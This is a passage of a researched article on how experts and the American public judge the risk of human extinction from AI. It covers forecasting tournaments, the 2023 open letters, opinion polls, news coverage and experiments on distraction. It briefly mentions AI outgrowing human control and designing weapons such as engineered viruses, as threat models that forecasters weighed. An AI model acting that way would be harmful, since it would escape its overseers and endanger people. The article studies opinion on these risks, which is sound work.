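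The sample was also easier to skew than Grace's. The organisers advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists, and with flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two recent papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. The survey is decent evidence that worry about AI catastrophe extended beyond a fringe before ChatGPT, but the share it found could easily be off by a lot.

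### Researchers as forecasters, and a tournament to test them

Dietterich also doubted that most people who answer such surveys do a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They write that their respondents aren't known to have unusual skill at forecasting, that experts in other fields have forecast badly, and that answers this far apart can't all be close to the truth.

Grace defends the survey on other grounds. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she says the survey shows this is false even if its forecasts are poor. She also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess about AI, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. The survey data support her first point. Her second is an argument about how to make decisions, and the survey can't show whether researchers'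 guesses are any good.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Over four stages, participants forecast individually, discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers.

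The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, so they paid bonuses to participants who accurately predicted what other participants would say and wrote persuasive arguments. The idea is that someone who understands both sides of a dispute may also judge it better, but no one yet knows whether that holds for forecasts about the distant future.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Their estimates for extinction from all causes were 6% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

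The experts' 3% is not far from the 5% that Grace's respondents gave for the next 100 years, but the tournament used a stricter definition. It counted only outcomes that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which excluded a world where billions survived under the permanent control of machines. The experts were also unusual. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out before the end, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. A more typical set of AI researchers might have given a lower figure on the same question.

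Superforecasters who gave low estimates often argued that killing everyone would be very hard, because people live on remote islands and in deserts and jungles, and an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down. Many also thought that AI had a long history of hype and might not become powerful enough this century. Those who gave higher estimates pointed to fast recent progress and to weapons an AI might design, such as engineered viruses.

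Disagreement about the pace of AI explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to do all human work cheaply arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters then put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants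 were.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described large teams of mostly anonymous people, hastily written notes, and waits of a week or more for a reply. One had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. Written debate among busy strangers changed few minds in the tournament, but people who could talk properly about a few questions might do better.

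The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than participants had predicted, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. These results weaken the part of the superforecasters' case that rested on AI being overhyped, but they don't affect the argument that even a very capable AI would struggle to kill everyone.

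## 2023: public warnings and the first mass polls

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of January, 60% of Americans had heard of it or something similar, according to a Monmouth University telephone poll of 805 adults. In the same poll, 55% were worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, gives the figure as 44% when Monmouth asked in 2015. Worry had grown before the well-known warnings of 2023, but two polls eight years apart can't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

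### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to AI companies. FLI asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest FLI came was to ask whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also asked about propaganda and lost jobs.

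Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio also signed, and the total later passed 31,000. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), FLI said that the letter had leaked before its planned release, that people had maliciously added false signatures, and that it had since checked the names at the top of the list. No executives of the leading AI companies signed, and none of those companies paused.

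Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited in support. A footnote in the letter refers to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called it "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wanted attention on harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They also complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders of AI systems to the systems themselves.

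The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related complaint in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* called FLI's letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises its target. FLI had accepted OpenAI's evidence that GPT-4 was "human-competitive", although high marks in exams written for people are weak evidence of how useful a model is at work.

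FLI replied that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". This was a reasonable reply, since the letter also asked for watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm, and Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of these proposals. Neither side offered evidence on whether warnings about the far future draw audiences' attention away from the present.

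### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* said that sounding the alarm had by then become "a popular pastime", and named Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those doing it. Hinton drew more notice because he had helped to invent the technology. Newspapers often repeated his remark about how hard it would be to stop "bad actors" from using AI for "bad things". That remark concerned misuse by people, but he also worried that machines might outgrow human control.

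The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Signatories called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". According to the preamble, the organisers kept the statement short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts who took those risks seriously see how many others did.

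The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign. Company heads who had stayed away from the March letter could more easily sign this one because it did not ask them to stop anything.

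That made some observers suspicious. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and suggested a link between the publicity and the companies' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say in the rules when lawmakers wrote them. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) also cited its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ..."

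Self-interest could explain why a chief executive signed, though a warning that is good for business can still be correct. Self-interest is a poor explanation for Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google, or for climate scientists with nothing to sell. Meta's leaders had much the same commercial interest as Altman but did not sign.

Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) repeated the complaint about neglected harms. Its columnist was sceptical about extinction and worried more that AI would slowly damage society, as social media had.

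The Center for AI Safety told journalists in a press release that its statement matched public feeling, because "61 percent of Americans believe AI threatens humanity's future". The figure appears to come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults earlier that month. According to AI Impacts, 61% believed that uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful" that they would put humanity's future at risk, but the press release omitted the word "could".

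### YouGov asks 20,810 people

On 3 April, six days after the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reported that 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, with 13% unsure. Random sampling error matters little in a sample this large, so the doubts are about the opt-in panel and the question.

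People on social media and in the press soon raised some of those doubts. The question came third, after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so respondents might already have been alarmed when they reached it.

YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time people first considered the end of humanity in general, then rated AI alongside eight other possible causes. The one in ten who called extinction from AI impossible skipped the question about concern, and the pause came up only after that question. The answers barely changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the order of the questions had apparently not produced the 46%.

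The list of causes put that number in context. AI came fifth of nine by the share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned:

- 66% for nuclear weapons, and the same for world war
- 53% for a pandemic
- 52% for climate change
- 46% for AI
- 42% for an act of God
- 37% for an asteroid impact
- 31% for a global inability to have children
- 25% for an alien invasion

One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including aliens. Some of them may have been carelessly answering yes to everything, as some people do in opt-in samples. If all of them were, removing them would leave 36 of every 90 respondents concerned about AI, lowering the figure from 46% to 40%. Such carelessness could inflate the result somewhat, but it could not account for most of it.

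Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

Age may partly explain why chatbot users were more worried about extinction than non-users. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older, and younger people were probably also heavier users. Worried people may also try chatbots because they are following the subject. The poll therefore does not establish that using a chatbot makes people afraid of extinction. YouGov did not report a comparison of users and non-users of the same age, which would help to separate these explanations. The result does count against the idea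 that only people who had never used the technology feared it.

YouGov also used the second poll to test the wording of its pause question. In the first poll, 69% had supported a six-month pause after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted one. In the second, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% with a version that added the critics' case. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, chance alone could produce differences of about 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

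### Rethink Priorities gets a calmer answer

On 14 April the think tank Rethink Priorities put different questions to 2,444 adults. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, explain that YouGov's question combined how likely people think extinction is with how much they worry about it, and that they wanted to separate the two.

Elsey and Moss recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where volunteers take paid surveys. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no extra reason to sign up. Elsey and Moss dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks. They then modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, and used census data to estimate how the country's population would answer. This adjustment has the same limits as weighting in other opt-in polls.

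Nine percent of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". Respondents also said how much they worried day to day about the negative effects of AI on their lives or on society. About 72% worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. That question covered every kind of harm from AI, so daily worry about extinction must have been rarer.

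When people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. AI finished last of the five named causes, behind asteroids and pandemics. The two organisations' April results look like this side by side:

| What people said | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, no date given | YouGov | 44% |
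| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| Worry a lot or more in daily life about AI's negative effects | Rethink Priorities | under 10% |
| AI is the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

These results don't contradict each other, because someone can find several catastrophes concerning, rank nuclear war first and rarely think about any of them. Much of the drop from 44% to 22% may come from the time limit, since YouGov's respondents could count events thousands of years away. The answer labels probably matter too. Rethink Priorities offered "only slightly likely", which some people may have chosen instead of "somewhat likely".

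People may also hide their views on AI extinction risk for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of Americans they thought saw extinction from AI within 10 years as at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, while only 9% of respondents said they held that view themselves. Elsey and Moss could not tell whether some respondents had hidden their fears or had just overestimated other people's.

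Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with everyday worry than expecting extinction was. Elsey and Moss suggest that job losses and other social effects are easier to picture than the end of the species. Their respondents were fairly hopeful overall, with 48% expecting more good than harm from AI and 31% expecting the reverse. In an earlier Monmouth poll, only 9% expected more good than harm, but Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answers.

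Numerical estimates were even less stable. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares two polls on the chance of extinction from AI by about the end of the century. In March, Public First gave people six answers to choose from, and the median was 1%. In June, the median in a second Rethink Priorities survey was 15%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in under three months. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimates, if they have any, must be far below 15%, because they rate several other threats as bigger. This argument assumes that people are more consistent about probabilities than most are, but it is a good reason not to quote the 15% alone.

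### What "concerned about the possibility" measures

Elsey and Moss list three ways to understand YouGov's question. Respondents could take it to be about how probable extinction from AI is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. They could also answer with some mixture of these.

A hypothetical nurse answering a poll thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is one in a million. She picks "very concerned" because "not very concerned" seems a callous answer to a question about the end of the human race. A hypothetical retired engineer thinks machines will probably replace humanity in a few centuries, but he picks "not very concerned" because everyone he knows will have died long before then. A newspaper would count the nurse among the Americans who fear extinction from AI and the engineer among those who don't, although he thinks it far more likely than she does.

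In YouGov's second poll, 62% of respondents said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may expect such an end without dreading it. Fewer respondents (44%) thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but slightly more (46%) were concerned about it.

Early in the poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about humanity ending from any cause. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and 46% about AI. YouGov called this the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. But respondents were reporting concern, and it isn't clearly an error to worry more about a named, vivid danger than an abstract one. A more cautious conclusion is that concern doesn't follow the rules of probability, so it shouldn't be converted into a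 probability estimate.

Concern about extinction can reasonably reflect both how likely it is and how bad it would be. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than most estimates of the death toll of the Second World War. A government might therefore care more about how concerned people are than about how likely they think extinction is.

For AI, the mixture may not have inflated the total by much either. In the same YouGov poll, the share calling extinction likely was only two points below the share who were concerned, though the two groups may not be the same people. The 46% is a fair measure of how many Americans express concern when a pollster asks, but not of how many expect AI to kill everyone or are deeply worried that it will.

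### Polls from an advocacy group

In August 2023 a new think tank, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), published its first poll. YouGov had questioned 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July. AIPI said it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to use the results to press lawmakers to act.

AIPI's poll measured how concerned voters were that AI could one day threaten humanity's survival. AI Impacts lists the answers as 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* added up the first three groups and presented the total as a belief, reporting that 76% of voters "believe" AI could one day pose such a threat. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* likewise reported that voters "thought" this.

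AIPI's scale also offered three levels of concern but only one answer for people who weren't concerned. In April, YouGov had included "not very concerned", and 23% chose it. If all of them had picked "somewhat concerned" instead, YouGov's total would have risen from 46% to 69%, close to AIPI's 76%. A real surge in concern between April and July is a less likely explanation, since YouGov found 43% concerned when it repeated its question in November.

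Leaving out a middle answer can have a similar effect. These polls all asked about the pace of AI development:

| Poll | Slower, or "too fast" | Middle answer | Faster, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS survey, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 72% | none listed | 8% or 12% |

The AIMS figures come from the Sentience Institute's survey, as reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. AIPI's press release says 8% wanted faster development. AI Impacts lists 12% for that question and 8% for a similar one, so AIPI may have combined the two in its release.

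A later poll for AIPI shows how much a forced choice can inflate support for slowing AI. It asked 1,053 people whether progress should be going faster or slower, with no other option, and 83% chose slower. Only 50% of the same people agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed. The second proposal is stronger, which explains some of the difference. But many of the 83% were probably content with the current pace or had no view, and had to choose one of the two answers.

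AIPI also asked longer questions that set out arguments for and against a policy. Even when a question gives both sides, its answer options can favour one of them. The later poll asked whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or on "more dangerous but unknown threats", and respondents chose the second by 53% to 19%. Gebru and colleagues would be unlikely to accept that the harms they describe are the weaker ones, and respondents who agreed with them had no option to say so.

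A sponsor's poll sometimes gets higher agreement even with identical wording. When asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, 70% of respondents agreed in AIPI's poll, 59% in Rethink Priorities' and 55% in YouGov's own. AIPI polled voters and the others polled adults in general, which may explain a little of the difference, but the rest of the questionnaire may explain more. AIPI also asked about hacking, job losses, AI catastrophes and whether AI makes people dumber. Anyone who read the sentence after several of these questions had more reasons to agree with it fresh in mind.

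AIPI's second poll, of 1,118 voters in early September, was also widely reported. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* said the result showed that the jury was "definitely unanimous".

These polls are still useful. AIPI published enough detail for outsiders to see which answers it had combined, and on some questions its results are close to those of pollsters with less at stake. It found 49% in favour of a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% against. Rethink Priorities, which described arguments for and against the March letter, found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against.

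Comparisons within a poll are also more reliable than its absolute percentages. AIPI reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned about a threat to the human race. A lopsided scale raises both figures, but there is no obvious reason it would raise one more than the other, so Democrats and Republicans probably did have similar levels of concern.

The best check on AIPI's results comes from Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI and recruits its panel at random. Within two weeks of AIPI's first poll, Pew surveyed 11,201 adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited. AIPI, an advocacy group, had found 62% concerned and 21% excited. Pew let people say they felt both equally, which lowered both shares, but concern outweighed excitement by more than in AIPI's poll. Polls on the pace of AI also gave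 similar results whoever paid for them, with between 2.5% and 12% of respondents wanting it to go faster.

AI remained a low political priority in 2023. According to AI Impacts, under 1% of Americans considered it the most important issue, and AIPI acknowledged in a press release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Everyday worry had barely risen either. When Rethink Priorities repeated its question in June, days after the extinction statement, about 32% worried at least a fair amount, up from 28%.

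## What news coverage of extinction risk does to its audience

News coverage could change whether people believe AI might cause extinction, how much they worry about it, or how they rank it against other problems. Any one of these can change without the others. In 2023, a year of alarming headlines, far more Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity than considered AI the most important issue. Most of the experiments that followed measured belief, and they provide less evidence about worry and priority than their titles suggest.

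### What newspapers have printed

The longest record of coverage comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot", and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing these terms. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any hopes or concerns from a fixed list that it expressed.

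Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Over the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

That rise started from a very low level. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, about eight a year. They counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern. They also treated the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion, which assumes that readers share the views it prints.

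Danger took up a larger share of AI coverage after the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a shift towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance", but danger in that analysis includes far more than extinction.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted extinction separately. They collected English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to pick out and classify the harms. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, these shares mentioned each kind:

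- 50.6% harms to society, including economic harms such as job losses (25.3%) and deception or manipulation (18.5%)
- 32.9% legal and rights issues, including privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%)
- 14.2% effects on thinking and emotions, such as over-reliance on AI
- 8.3% unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent
- 7.2% existential risks, including extinction and loss of control
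- 1.9% environmental damage

An article could fall into more than one group. Compared with existential harms, economic harms appeared about three and a half times as often and discrimination nearly twice as often. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

The 7.2% could easily be off by a few percentage points. In a check against human coders, GPT-4o put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from retrieving about three quarters of the articles they wanted, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented.

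The choice of categories matters even more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, sorted articles from six countries into a different set of risks, and 20% of the American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That figure overstates coverage of extinction, because the category also includes chatbots that give bad answers. Left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about failures of that kind, such as safeguards that users could easily get around, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI annihilating humanity.

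### The distraction argument

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the 2023 pause letter worried that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. That year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called in *Scientific American* for a focus on real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype". The editors of *Nature* also urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to discuss risk in public.

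The complaint predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar remarks that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Such a distraction could arise because readers may have a limited capacity for worry, editors limited space, and governments limited time and money. A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate threats, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts the committee's view and adds that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can draw attention away from people in poorer countries whom AI is already harming.

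*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes several steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One step is that such talk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the talk of extinction. It concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

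The counts by Allaham and colleagues make it hard to argue that extinction crowded other harms out of the news. A milder effect is still possible, because the counts treat a front-page story and a passing mention the same, and nobody knows what editors would have printed if they hadn't covered extinction.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments to test whether stories about AI extinction risk distract readers from AI's immediate harms. They published the results in *PNAS* as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were Prolific volunteers, in samples balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21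 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

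Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi called this "capability", but later realised that it might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how much impact it would have if it occurred.

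These are the effects they report for the extinction headlines:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
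| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, we would expect three or four to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

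The extinction headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, a small change equal to roughly 7% of the scale's range. Ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

The only result that supports the distraction argument is a 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The third experiment was also precise enough to detect most distraction effects large enough to matter. Its effects and uncorrected p-values imply that a fall of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely in any of its ten-point ratings of immediate harm.

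Participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. Perhaps many did not picture everyone dying, or gave any serious harm a high score.

When Hoes announced the results on social media, she referred to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains about the phrase, but points out that any bias she had was probably against talk of extinction. She drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

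The ratings of capability, likelihood and impact measure people's beliefs about AI, but not how worried they felt or which problems they would choose over others. The first two experiments also included rankings, feelings about AI and a petition, but the short article concentrates on the three ratings. It is good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't lower people's ratings of present harms, and weaker evidence about what people worry about or want governments to do first.

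### Five headlines and months of news

These experiments compared people who read five headlines in a survey with a control group that read nothing, so they couldn't measure what happens when extinction stories take newspaper space from other stories. Someone who reads about superintelligence every week, but never about hiring software that rejects qualified women, may not learn that the software exists.

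A single reading also can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether repeated warnings add to it or just bore people. Outside experiments, people choose their own news, and those who are already worried may choose more coverage of extinction risk. Readers' ratings also can't show what happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

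Research on climate messages gives another reason for caution. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that reading such letters could engage American parents' emotions without changing their behaviour. The researchers suggest that one exposure may be too little to shift deeper beliefs.

A better test would follow the same people and their news habits for years. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans were especially concerned about unintended consequences of AI science and that their views of it did not improve between 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with the growing coverage of AI's dangers, but the paper calls for future work on whether media exposure causes such views.

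Months of headlines in 2023 seem to have had little effect on worry. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction from AI was no higher in November than in April. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Even worried people may rarely type those exact phrases, but the contrast between the two kinds of news is still striking.

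### Long arguments, fear and action

An hour-long event on the subject seems to change beliefs more than a few headlines do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the mean estimate of the risk among 89 audience members rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

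Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, though agreeing with such a statement is a weak measure of priority.

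The study had no comparison group, the speaker helped write up the results, and about half of the audience did not complete both surveys. People may also feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just listened to for an hour. The small movement among experts does fit with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts about AI safety, though the change was too small to rule out chance.

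Campaigners also want to know whether fear makes people act or disengage. One experiment assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation more, because it also strengthened readers' belief that regulation could work. Both made people more likely to seek information and discuss the risk, so there was no sign that fear made them disengage, at least in the short run.

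Trippenbach and colleagues expect fear of extinction to backfire. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that few can relate a machine takeover to their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

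The ranking is useful to anyone who must choose one message, but it does not show that extinction messages fail. A message can rank last and still persuade people, and the test had no comparison group that saw no message. The ranking also doesn't support the idea that people avoid reminders of death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above those about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public on AI and argued for concrete themes from the start, though the voting method does not favour those themes.

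People who reject extinction warnings usually cite disbelief or other priorities rather than dread. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the 2023 statement, many said that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. These answers don't rule out dread, because people may not notice or admit that a subject frightens them.

None of these studies shows that a warning leads to political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* set out to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but it recorded only their preferences. That is a serious gap, judging by *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Its two experiments, with 14,779 people, tested whether chatbots could change participants' opinions or get them to do things such as sign real petitions and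 donate to charity. The chatbots did both, but their effects on opinions did not predict their effects on behaviour. These experiments were not about extinction warnings, but they are a good reason not to treat a higher p(doom) as a sign that someone will act.

### Who delivers the warning

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who sell AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that presenting AI as immensely powerful helps companies raise money but frightens potential customers.

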